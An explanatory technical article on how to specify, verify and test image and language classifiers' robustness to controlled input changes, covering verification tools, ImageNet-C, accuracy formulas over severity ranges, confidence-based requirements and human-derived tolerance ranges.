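# Specifying and Testing Classifier Robustness to Controlled Changes in Input

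## What a robustness requirement for a classifier is made of

A robustness requirement states how well a classifier must work when its inputs change in a particular way, such as when the light dims, the head in a photo turns, or a typist makes mistakes. A typical requirement is "at least 95% accuracy while the face is within 30 degrees of the camera." Both figures are examples from *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment Under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021), which introduced AuditAI, a framework for checking models before release. Nobody can check this requirement as written, because it leaves several choices open. Somebody has to settle those choices, and then either prove that the model meets the requirement or test the model and argue from the results.

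### Classifiers, scores and accuracy

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list: glasses or no glasses, one of ten digits, one of a thousand kinds of object. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose numerical settings (the weights) a training procedure adjusts on labelled examples. As Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, explains, the last layer of such a network usually produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns raw scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into positive numbers that add up to 1,

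$$y_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{x_j}},$$

and the class with the highest score wins. Raw scores of 2 for "glasses" and 1 for "no glasses" become 0.73 and 0.27, so the answer is "glasses". With only two classes, designers often keep a single score between 0 and 1 and choose a cut-off. Dimming the photo will nearly always shift the scores a little. The answer changes only when another class takes the lead or the single score crosses the cut-off.

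Accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Developers measure it on a test set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. A test set contains only what its collectors happened to gather. If 2% of its photos show a head turned by more than 20 degrees, a classifier that gets all of those wrong can still score 98%. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) warned that test data usually do not fully represent future data.

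A classifier can be accurate on clean images and still do poorly on changed ones. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of Tamil handwritten characters, compares nine networks on clean and damaged images. Two of them, MnasNet and ShuffleNet, classify more than 97% of the clean characters correctly. On the damaged ones they average 1.85 and 1.55 times as many errors as a reference network, while the best of the nine averages 0.75 times as many. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests nine models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures. On one question set, the models scored between 85% and 91% with clean pictures, and each lost 26 to 34 percentage points under whichever of 133 image changes lowered its score most.

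### Five choices in one sentence

The first part of a robustness requirement is what changes in the input, here the angle of the head. A controlled variation is a change to an input along one named factor, by an amount that the tester sets. Testers prefer changes that don't affect the right answer. Turning a head doesn't change whether the person is wearing glasses, so the label of the original photo still applies to the turned one. Otherwise, somebody has to work out the right answer for each new input. Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem, and Zhang and colleagues consider it especially bad in machine learning.

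The amount of a controlled variation is its severity. It can be a number in real units (12 degrees, five typos) or a level on a scale that someone devised. The range is the set of severities over which the requirement must hold: 0 to 30 degrees in the example, though the requirement should also state whether that covers only left and right or up and down as well. The range should leave out severities at which a wrong answer is poor evidence against the classifier. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for image models, omits the strongest of five levels of image damage because the damage often hides the object. Levels are not comparable across variations, so a limit such as "up to medium severity" is meaningful only for a named variation. Saxena and colleagues found that their strongest dimming lowered the models' scores by 1.6 points on average, while their mildest frosted-glass blur lowered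 them by 8.1.

A requirement for accuracy must also define what counts as a right output. The obvious choice is the correct label, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a different condition in their worked example, a classifier for whether a person wears glasses. Its answer for a face turned by less than 30 degrees must match its answer for the same face seen straight on. Testing this condition requires no labels, but a classifier that misses a pair of glasses at every angle would pass.

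A requirement also needs a threshold, the lowest accuracy or other score that counts as a pass. How high to set it depends on how many errors the application can tolerate. A threshold of 95% accuracy on faces means little unless the requirement also states which faces are tested and in what mix. The auditor can also start with a threshold and look for the conditions under which the model meets it. In another example from the AuditAI paper, the threshold is 86% and the auditor looks for the range of lighting in which the model reaches it.

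The remaining phrase, "while the face is within 30 degrees", can mean at every angle or on average over the angles. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time up to 20 degrees and 88% of the time from 20 to 30. Averaged evenly over the range, its accuracy is about 95.3%, which passes. At 25 degrees its accuracy is 88%, which fails. A stricter reading would require the classifier to be right at every angle for 95% of people, so an error at any angle would count as a failure for that person. Each of these requirements has its own formula, and a classifier can pass one and fail another.

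It also matters who chooses the range and the threshold. In the pipeline that Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe, a designer trains the model, an auditor draws up the requirements and checks them, and a model that fails goes back to the designer. A model that passes reaches the end-user with a spec sheet listing the ranges over which it met its requirements, and the user decides from it where to rely on the model. Zhang and colleagues describe a workflow in which the developers work out what users expect and plan the tests. A developer who also acts as auditor can settle on a range that the model happens to pass. The end-user has to live with the errors but doesn't pick the range or the threshold in either arrangement.

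### Verification and testing

Making these choices turns the requirement into a specification, an exact statement of which inputs it covers and what the classifier must do on them. Verification means proving mathematically that the specification holds for all these inputs. Testing means running the classifier on chosen or sampled inputs and checking the outputs.

Suppose that, for one face, the correct class outscores the next-highest class by $4 - 0.1a$ when the head angle is $a$ degrees. The lead is 1 at 30 degrees and larger at smaller angles, which verifies that the classifier is right at every angle from 0 to 30 degrees, including untested ones. A tester who runs the classifier only at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees gets four right answers but still has to guess about 17 degrees. Real networks can't be reduced to a one-line formula, so verification is hard and testing is common.

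Verification also needs a property that can be stated mathematically. Bollig points out that there is no realistic way to define "this picture shows a dog" mathematically, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. But we can state mathematically that small changes to a given picture must not change the answer. Researchers are therefore interested in local robustness, the property that the predicted class stays the same for every input in a set around one given input.

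*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the sort of problem that verification tools compete on. For example, a tool is given a network that reads handwritten digits, one image, a limit on how far the image may change, and a time limit. The tool must either prove that no permitted change alters the network's answer or find a counterexample, which is an input that the specification covers and on which the classifier violates it. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply its counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest edition.

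A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes an existing verifier that was unsound because of a bug. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which should have made no real difference to the verification. The verifier then reported a verified accuracy of 98.42%, which is the share of test images that the classifier got right and for which the verifier reported the answer as proved stable. Of the 10,000 test images, Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 that the verifier had passed. Because a false proof does so much damage, the competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for an incorrect one.

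A verifier based on sound mathematics can still be wrong about a network in use, because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the precision and order of the operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) misled every verifier they tested with networks built to exploit such details of the machine they run on.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the specification holds. A sound verifier can be incomplete. For example, the claim that $x - x$ stays below 0.5 for every $x$ between 0 and 1 is true, since the value is always 0. But a verifier that bounds each term separately uses only the range 0 to 1 for both, so it concludes that the difference lies between −1 and 1 and cannot decide whether the claim holds. PyRAT, one of the tools in the 2025 competition, is complete for networks built from ReLU units,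 which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. However, a complete tool that hits the time limit scores the same as an incomplete one that gives up.

### Natural variation and attacks

Much of this work on small pixel changes grew out of research on adversarial perturbations, which an attacker computes to make a particular classifier fail. Dusk, fog and turning heads are natural variation, which nobody aims at the classifier. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) framed the difference as one between average and worst-case performance. For a classifier $f$ and images $x$ with labels $y$, they defined corruption robustness as $\mathbb{E}_{c}[P(f(c(x)) = y)]$, the accuracy averaged over corruptions $c$, weighted roughly by how often each occurs. Adversarial robustness is $\min_{\|\delta\|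 < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$, the accuracy under the worst addition $\delta$ within a small limit $b$. Strength in one does not guarantee strength in the other. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. A small limit on pixel changes also excludes most natural variation, since turning a head by 5 degrees changes many pixels by a large amount. A requirement that must hold at every head angle concerns the worst case of a natural variation, so the distinction between average and worst case does not quite separate natural from adversarial changes when writing requirements.

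### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich also created ImageNet-C, the best-known test of natural variation in images. They wrote programs that damage the validation photos of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of object, in 15 ways, including noise, motion blur, fog, brightness and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, so the benchmark contains 75 damaged versions of each photo. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent benchmark for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images in ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the corruptions used in the test.

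Since some corruptions are harder than others, they did not simply average the errors. For each corruption $c$ they added up a classifier's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five levels $s$ and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in 2019. Its error rate on clean photos was 45% lower than AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%), so the improvement on clean images carried over only partly to corrupted ones. ResNet-50's scores on individual corruptions also varied widely, from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur.

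Of the five choices above, ImageNet-C specifies the variations, the range, the judgement (the correct label) and the average, but not a threshold, so it ranks classifiers without passing or failing any of them. Its final score adds up results across levels, so it does not show the level at which a classifier starts to go wrong. Papers also calculate mCE differently, so readers should check which version they are looking at. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses 19 corruption types and a different reference network. *ODF-Net* (2026) omits the division and notes that its figures are not comparable with the usual ones.

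ImageNet-C is no longer a hard test for the strongest models. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 for the large image model of that name with a simple classifier on top, compared with 22.7 for PEcore, 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. Because mCE divides a model's error by AlexNet's, which cannot exceed 100%, DINOv3's average error on the corrupted photos must be below 19.6%. Its error on clean photos is 11.6%.

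A good score on ImageNet-C may reflect practice on the test conditions more than general robustness. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) showed that the huge web image collections now used for training already contain blur, noise and compression much like those in the test. The paper therefore introduced six deliberately odd distortions, such as rebuilding a photo from small tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers, each at five levels of strength. One large model classified 99.8% of clean images correctly but only 24.6% of those covered with stickers. Extra training on the distortions raised the second figure to 67.4%, so the damaged images still held usable information. Across 58 models and 19 human volunteers, the best models still matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions. People did better at the strongest level of one distortion, which redraws the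 picture in bent vertical lines.

Small classifiers do much worse. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests two compact models, sped up by processing fewer image pieces, on two newer and harder corruption sets. At severity 5, their average accuracy is between 41% and 51%, and it drops to about 16% under simulated bit errors.

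## Ways to state an accuracy requirement over a range

We can write each reading of "at least 95% accuracy while the face is within 30 degrees of the camera" using the following notation. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x_1, \dots, x_N$ the test inputs and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ their correct labels. Write $T(x, s)$ for the input $x$ after a controlled variation of severity $s$, such as a photo dimmed by $s$ percent, and let $s$ range from $a$ to $b$. Let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

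### Local robustness and verified accuracy

For a single input $x$, local robustness requires the answer to stay the same over the whole range:

$$f(T(x,s)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } [a,b].$$

Verification researchers mostly work with pixel changes and write the condition as $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the pixel values may move. This condition fits a general pattern that Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) described in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, in which a specification states which altered inputs are allowed, how far they may be from the original by some chosen measure, and what behaviour counts as a failure.

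Local robustness suits inputs that matter individually, such as the standard image of each road sign. It gives no information about other inputs, and it does not take the labels into account. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, raise the case of a classifier that gets the original wrong and a changed copy right, which the formula above counts as a violation because of the correct answer.

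Verified accuracy covers a whole test set and requires correct answers:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the verifier proves } f(T(x_i,s)) = y_i \text{ for every } s \text{ in } [a,b]\big]$$

The verified error is 1 minus this figure. It counts both inputs with a known counterexample and inputs that the verifier could not settle, and the second group can be large. In *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025) ran αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier, on 305 local robustness problems with CIFAR-10 photos. It proved 72.1% of them, found counterexamples to 14.4% and ran out of time on the other 13.4%. Robustness therefore holds for between 72.1% and 85.6% of the problems, but counting only the proofs gives the lower figure.

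An attack, a computer search for counterexamples, supplies the upper figure, since an input that it breaks is certainly not robust. Mu and Lim note that a substantial gap often remains between the upper and lower figures. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) tries to narrow the gap by improving the verification of each input. A complete verifier could in principle close it, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size.

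Verified accuracy suits uses where one error anywhere in the range would be serious and the network is small enough to verify. Under this measure, an image that fails at one brightness counts the same as an image that fails at all of them.

### Accuracy across the range

Most testers start from the accuracy at a given severity,

$$A(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(T(x_i,s)) = y_i],$$

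and a requirement with threshold $\theta$ can demand $A(s) \ge \theta$ for every $s$ in the range. This form suits conditions that last. A camera on an unlit road works in the dark all night, and high accuracy at noon is no help to the people who rely on it then. Accuracy at each severity also shows where a classifier starts to fail. *CNS-Bench* (2025) looks for such failure points under 14 gradual changes of weather and style, which it produces with an image generator.

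The threshold can also be a fixed fraction of the model's own accuracy on unchanged inputs. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports the lowest of five severity levels at which accuracy drops below such a threshold. This is useful for comparing how quickly models deteriorate, but it requires less accuracy from weak models. If the fraction is 90%, a model that starts at 98% fails once it drops below 88.2%, while a model that starts at 60% can drop to 54%.

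A requirement on the average over the range is weaker:

$$\bar{A} = \int_a^b A(s)\,w(s)\,ds \ge \theta,$$

where the weights $w(s)$ add up to 1 over the range. Even weights treat all severities alike. Weights that follow how often each severity occurs make $\bar{A}$ a forecast of the overall accuracy in use, which is what somebody needs to estimate the total number of errors. The choice can decide the result for the earlier classifier with 99% accuracy up to 20 degrees and 88% from 20 to 30. If 90% of the faces it meets are within 20 degrees, its weighted accuracy is 97.9%. If only half of them are, it is 93.5%, and the classifier fails a 95% requirement. Neither average reveals that it does badly beyond 20 degrees.

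Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, use the share of the range in which accuracy stays at or above the threshold:

$$R = \frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \mathbf{1}[A(s) \ge \theta]\,ds$$

The classifier in the last example has $R = 67\%$ for a threshold of 95%, because it meets the threshold over 20 of the 30 degrees. With a threshold of 80%, Arcaini and colleagues found that a handwritten digit classifier scored 100% for added noise, 65.9% for zoom and 4.6% for image compression. A breast cancer classifier scored 43.8% for noise and 100% for compression. These figures give a quick overview of which variations a classifier tolerates, but they don't show where in the range it fails or how badly, since an accuracy of 79% counts the same as one of 20%. They also depend heavily on where the range ends. If the range in the head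 example were cut to 20 degrees, the same classifier would score 100%.

The share is also slow to measure accurately. Testing 1,000 images at 1,000 severities takes about 28 hours if each change takes a tenth of a second, but testing fewer severities can miss dips in accuracy. Arcaini and colleagues show an accuracy curve on which ten evenly spaced tests all pass, suggesting a share of 100%, although the true share is much lower. They assume a limit on how sharply the curve can bend, and test the midpoint between two severities only if a curve within that limit could cross the threshold there. For zoomed digits, this cut the time from 1,772 minutes to 42 and gave a share of 67.6% instead of 65.9%. Evenly spaced tests at 41 severities happened to get 65.9% in the same time, but for blur they were off by 6 points, while the new method was off by 0.1. The method's error bound is valid only if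 the assumed limit on bending is right.

### The probability of a right answer

The last form chooses the severity at random. For a distribution $D$ of severities, the probability that the classifier gets a varied copy of $x$ right is

$$p(x) = P_{s \sim D}\big[f(T(x,s)) = y\big].$$

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits Webb and colleagues (2018) with introducing this approach. Many papers, including *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026), use the variant in which the classifier's answer for a changed input must match its answer for the original.

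The average of $p(x)$ over the test set equals $\bar{A}$ with weights taken from $D$, so it does not give a new kind of requirement. A requirement is different if it applies a limit to each input separately, for instance "for at least 95% of images, the classifier is right on at least 99% of varied copies." This is a compromise between the average and the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as robustness to most changes rather than all.

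*PRBench* (2025) argues that the compromise is practical because many applications only need the risk of an error to stay below an acceptable level. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) adds that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary where nobody is attacking the model. Both arguments depend on $D$ resembling the conditions of use, which are often unknown. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) therefore proposes a cautious estimate for an unknown distribution. Errors can also cluster. A classifier may be right on 97% of varied copies of a face but wrong at every angle from 29 to 30 degrees, so it would consistently fail for someone whose desk puts them at 29.5 degrees.

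Mu and Lim object that the form is hard to read. A limited sample cannot show for certain whether $p(x)$ reaches its limit, so the result also comes with a probability that it is wrong. The full statement then contains a probability about a probability about a probability, and two of its parameters need justification.

### One hundred images at eleven brightness settings

Suppose a tester runs a classifier on 100 images at 11 brightness settings. The classifier makes 4 errors at each setting and never gets the same image wrong twice. Its accuracy is 96% at every setting, but the errors fall on $11 \times 4 = 44$ different images, so it classifies only 56 images correctly at all settings.

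Whether the classifier meets a 95% requirement depends on the order of two phrases. The tester can require that, for each setting, at least 95% of images are right:

$$\text{for every } s: \quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(T(x_i,s)) = y_i] \ge 0.95$$

The classifier passes with 96%. Or the tester can require that, for at least 95% of images, the answer is right at each setting:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x_i,s)) = y_i \text{ for every } s\big] \ge 0.95$$

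Now it fails with 56%. Any classifier that meets the second requirement also meets the first, because an image classified correctly at every setting counts toward the accuracy at each one, but a classifier can meet the first without meeting the second.

| What the tester measures | Result | At least 95%? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at each setting | 96% at all 11 | Yes |
| Accuracy averaged over the settings | 96% | Yes |
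| Share of settings with accuracy of 95% or more | 100% | Yes |
| Probability that a random image at a random setting is right | 96% | Yes |
| Share of images right on at least 90% of settings | 100% | Yes |
| Share of images right at every setting | 56% | No |
| Verified accuracy over the whole brightness range | At most 56% | No |

The 90% row passes because the classifier labels each of the 44 images correctly at 10 of the 11 settings, or 90.9%. With a minimum of 95% per image, the result would be 56% again. Verified accuracy could be lower still, since the classifier may make more errors between the 11 settings.

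Accuracy at each setting does not determine how many images are classified correctly at every setting. If all the errors fell on the same 4 images, the other 96 would be correct at every setting and the classifier would meet both requirements. In general, with an error rate of $e$ at each of $k$ settings, the share of images that are correct at every setting lies between $1 - ke$ (or zero, if that is negative) and $1 - e$. A tester who wants the exact share has to keep the results for each image, not only the totals.

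The appropriate order depends on who the errors affect. A shop that counts its customers by camera needs the right rate at each light level, and it doesn't matter to the shop which customers the system misses. But a door that recognises residents would lock out 44 out of 100 people at some time of day.

Real classifiers show the same gap between accuracy at random points in a range and accuracy at every point tested. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated handwritten digits by up to 30 degrees either way. A standard network classified 95.7% of randomly rotated digits correctly, but it classified only 71.0% correctly at every angle in a grid. When they also shifted the digits by up to 3 pixels, the figures were 94.2% and 26.0%, and for ImageNet photos with both changes they were 63.4% and 31.4%. The angles at which a network failed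 did not form one continuous stretch, so right answers at two angles are no evidence that it is right in between. Training on rotated and shifted digits raised the 26.0% to 95.8%, but the same kind of training barely helped on ImageNet.

Larger models have reduced the gap between average and worst-case results without closing it. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the frame of ImageNet photos by a few pixels. For shifts of 9 pixels, the large image model DINOv2 kept its answer on 95.9% of random shifts, but on only 84.2% of photos under the worst shift. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that answers questions about pictures. It changed its answer on 6.2% of shifted copies, and on at least one shifted copy for 16.8% of pictures. Over all the changes they tried, including text pasted onto the picture, the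 figures were 7.9% and 37.6%.

Rewording questions can change many individual results while changing average accuracy only slightly. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models several wordings of each question. Average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 percentage points, but up to 47% of the sets of wordings had conflicting results. GPT-4.1's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 94.0% to 89.7%, and its results conflicted on 15% of the problems. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), four models that read pathology slides showed no measurable loss of accuracy under rewording, but 8% to 23% of their answers changed.

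The averages hold steady partly because harmful and helpful changes in prediction cancel out. In the picture-shifting test, Wani and colleagues counted 694 changes from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, so 1,312 changes reduced the number of correct predictions by only 76. The changes don't always cancel. For one model that Saxena and colleagues examined, the rate of harmful changes rose from 1.8% at low severity to 6.3% at high severity, while the rate of helpful ones never exceeded 1.8%, so the fall in accuracy was a fair measure of the harm.

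### Taking the classifier's confidence into account

None of these forms uses the softmax score of the answer. Afzal and colleagues express this score as a percentage, call it the classifier's confidence, and use it to define two requirements, one weaker than local robustness and one stronger.

Relaxed robustness disregards errors with low confidence. For an original image $x$ and a confidence threshold $\tau$, every permitted altered image $x'$ must satisfy

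$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{or} \quad \text{conf}(x') < \tau.$$

In one example, a network was 85.6% confident that a photo showed a horse. After each pixel was changed by at most 16/255 of the full scale, it answered "deer" with 24.1% confidence. The network therefore violates ordinary local robustness on this photo. But it satisfies relaxed robustness with an 80% threshold, because the verifier proved that no permitted change leads to a wrong answer with 80% confidence or more.

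Strong robustness also counts a collapse in confidence as a failure. If the confidence on the original is at least $\tau_1$, every permitted $x'$ must satisfy

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{conf}(x') > \tau_2.$$

If changing a photo of a ship could lower the classifier's confidence from 96.2% to 22.2%, the photo violates this requirement for $\tau_2 = 30\%$, even though the classifier still labels the changed photo "ship".

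Verifiers work best with linear conditions on the raw scores, and softmax is not linear. Afzal and colleagues therefore replace the condition on confidence with one on the top score's lead over the runner-up. For a threshold $\tau$ in percent, the critical lead is $\delta = -\ln(100/\tau - 1)$, which is 1.39 for 80%. Any answer with a smaller lead has less than 80% confidence, so the proofs are sound. But with ten classes, an answer with a lead of 1.39 can have a confidence as low as 30.8%, so a reported violation of the 80% requirement may have a confidence well below 80%. Afzal and colleagues add the condition to the network as a few extra layers, so existing verifiers can check it without modification.

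The results varied widely between datasets. For handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 60% to 95% led to more proofs and fewer violations. For traffic signs it made no difference. At every threshold up to 98%, 42 of the 45 problems had counterexamples, 3 timed out and none had a proof. In one counterexample, the network classified an 80 km/h sign as a 120 km/h sign with 99.99% confidence. Of 18 ImageNet problems, 11 timed out at every threshold. For the other seven, the verifier initially found one violation and six proofs, and the violation became a proof at a threshold of 90%.

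Relaxed robustness suits a system that hands its low-confidence answers to a person, with $\tau$ set to the confidence below which it does so. If nobody checks those answers, relaxed robustness allows low-confidence errors that somebody will act on. Strong robustness suits a system in which a drop in confidence is itself a problem, for example because it causes too many handovers.

A network can pass either requirement too easily. With $\tau_1 = 57.5\%$, all the handwritten digits passed strong robustness trivially because the networks' confidence was below that threshold for every original. A developer could also cause this deliberately by scaling down the raw scores. For example, two raw scores of 5 and 1 give a confidence of 98.2%. Dividing all raw scores by 4 lowers the confidence to 73.1% without changing any answers. Enough scaling brings all confidences below $\tau$ and $\tau_1$, so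 the network passes both requirements without correcting any errors. An auditor who uses either form should first check that the classifier's confidence matches how often it is right.

### Whether a counterexample is a genuine failure

Another reason to disregard some counterexamples is that a person might agree with the classifier. A sloppy 0 can look much like a 6, and changing a few pixels can make it look more like a 6 than a 0. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterexample as a false positive if the classifier's answer is among the labels that a domain expert would accept for the changed image.

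Since no expert could look at thousands of images, other networks served as a stand-in, with 9 for digits and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label was acceptable if about 30% of these networks chose it. By this rule, 48 of one digit network's 695 counterexamples were false positives (6.9%), as were 12 of one CIFAR-10 network's 615 (2.0%). Checking the counterexamples by eye showed that the rule had missed many false positives. The corrected counts are 79 of the 695 digits, or 11.4% (the paper gives 12.86%), and 35 of the 615 photos, or 5.7%.

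They conclude that local robustness is overly conservative and keeps verifiers from approving trustworthy models. Their figures support only a mild version of this. When they changed the specification to accept any label that the stand-in gave the original image, the number of proofs for the digit network rose from 294 to 307. There were still 682 counterexamples, and they judged 660 of them genuine, so most of the failures came from the network's fragility rather than an unfair specification.

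A specification can also list acceptable confusions, such as 4 with 9, or one kind of vehicle with another. Afzal and colleagues tested this on 395 digit and CIFAR-10 problems, and the share with counterexamples fell from 15.7% to 11.4%. Every problem that satisfies ordinary local robustness also satisfies the tolerant version, but the share proved fell from 71.7% to 59.0%. The tolerant condition is more complicated, and the verifier ran out of time on 29.6% of the problems instead of 12.7%. It therefore makes sense to try the ordinary condition first and use the tolerant one only where that fails.

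## Setting the range from human performance

The end point of a range can decide whether a classifier passes, so an auditor should be able to justify it. One possible justification is that people can still do the task at that point. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020), Hu, Salay and colleagues proposed that a vision system should tolerate any change that makes no difference to human perception. As an illustration, they added random noise to a street photo. According to a visibility formula, the noise was too faint for a person to notice. The object detector YOLO v4 then labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car that it had missed before.

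That involved a single photo and no actual viewers. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a full procedure and collected data from about 2,000 people.

### Choosing the variations

The procedure starts with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 things that can go wrong in machine vision, including problems with the light source and the camera. Hu and colleagues removed the entries that a change to a single image can't represent, such as changes over time and faults in the algorithm, which left 954. They then took 50 image changes from ImageNet-C and the Albumentations software library and looked for an entry that matched each one. Defocus blur, for example, matches an entry about the focus of the camera. They found matches for 45 of the changes, and 31 of those could vary continuously.

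They kept one change per checklist entry, which left eight: shifts in the colour channels (RGB), contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise, which alters each pixel at random. Each change corresponds to a known hazard on the checklist, but the eight cover only a small part of its 954 entries.

### A score for visual change

The settings of an image editor make a poor scale of severity. Brightening a dark photo makes the objects in it easier to see, while brightening a bright photo by the same amount can wash them out. Hu and colleagues therefore measure severity on the resulting image. For an original $x$ and a changed copy $x'$, the visual change is

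$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image,} \\ 1 - \text{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the information a viewer could extract from the original is still available in the copy. It is 1 for a copy as good as the original and above 1 for an improved one. A separate formula determines whether the change is visible. A brightened photo of a car had a visual change of 0.507, and a heavily blurred one had a visual change of 0.985.

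VIF comes from a mathematical model of human vision that suits changes that weaken the image or add noise locally, but not rotation. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) compared a range of image-quality scores with human thresholds for noticing rotation, scaling and shifts, and none of the scores reproduced those thresholds. An auditor therefore can't use the visual-change score to justify "within 30 degrees of the camera". Showing people faces at a series of angles and using the angle as the severity would be better.

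### Finding where people start to fail

Hu and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw a photo for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain, and then chose "car" or "not car". For each variation, five people judged each of 1,000 ImageNet photos and five judged its changed copy, for 80,000 answers in total. No participant saw two versions of the same photo. A smaller experiment applied four of the variations to CIFAR-10 photos.

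Hu and colleagues then grouped the photos by amount of visual change, smoothed the results and looked for the smallest change at which people were significantly less accurate than on the originals. Everything up to that limit, $t_c$, is the human-tolerated range for accuracy. They found a separate limit, $t_p$, for how consistently people gave the same answer for the original and the changed photo.

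| Variation | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: consistency | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
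| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |

For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's worked example gives 0.80 and 0.86 instead of 0.87. The two limits for contrast are far apart, which suggests that people's answers began to change long before their accuracy fell, because new errors and new correct answers roughly cancelled out. Nobody judged both versions of a photo, so the consistency figures also include disagreement between people.

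The limits depend on the size of the experiment as well as on human vision, because a small experiment can detect only a large drop in accuracy. Suppose people classify 95% of the originals correctly. With 250 answers in a group, a test at the usual 5% level detects a drop once accuracy falls to about 92%, but with 50 answers it has to fall to 88%. Smoothing across groups reduces this effect, but a smaller experiment still tends to produce a wider human-tolerated range.

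### Correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation

Hu and colleagues define two requirements over these ranges. Correctness-preservation requires the classifier's accuracy on changed images within the range, $m_{t_c}$, to be no lower than its accuracy on the originals, $m_0$:

$$m_{t_c} \ge m_0$$

The auditor needs labels to check this. Prediction-preservation needs none, because it concerns only whether the classifier keeps its answer. The share of answers that stay the same within the range, $s_{t_p}$, must be at least as high as the share that stay the same under minimal change, $s_0$:

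$$s_{t_p} \ge s_0$$

Minimally changed images are those with the lowest visual change, such as the lowest 5% in the human experiment. The originals can't serve as the comparison because a classifier always agrees with itself on an identical image, so $s_0$ would be 100%.

The reliability distance is the shortfall, $m_0 - m_{t_c}$ or $s_0 - s_{t_p}$. A classifier meets the requirement if the distance is zero or negative.

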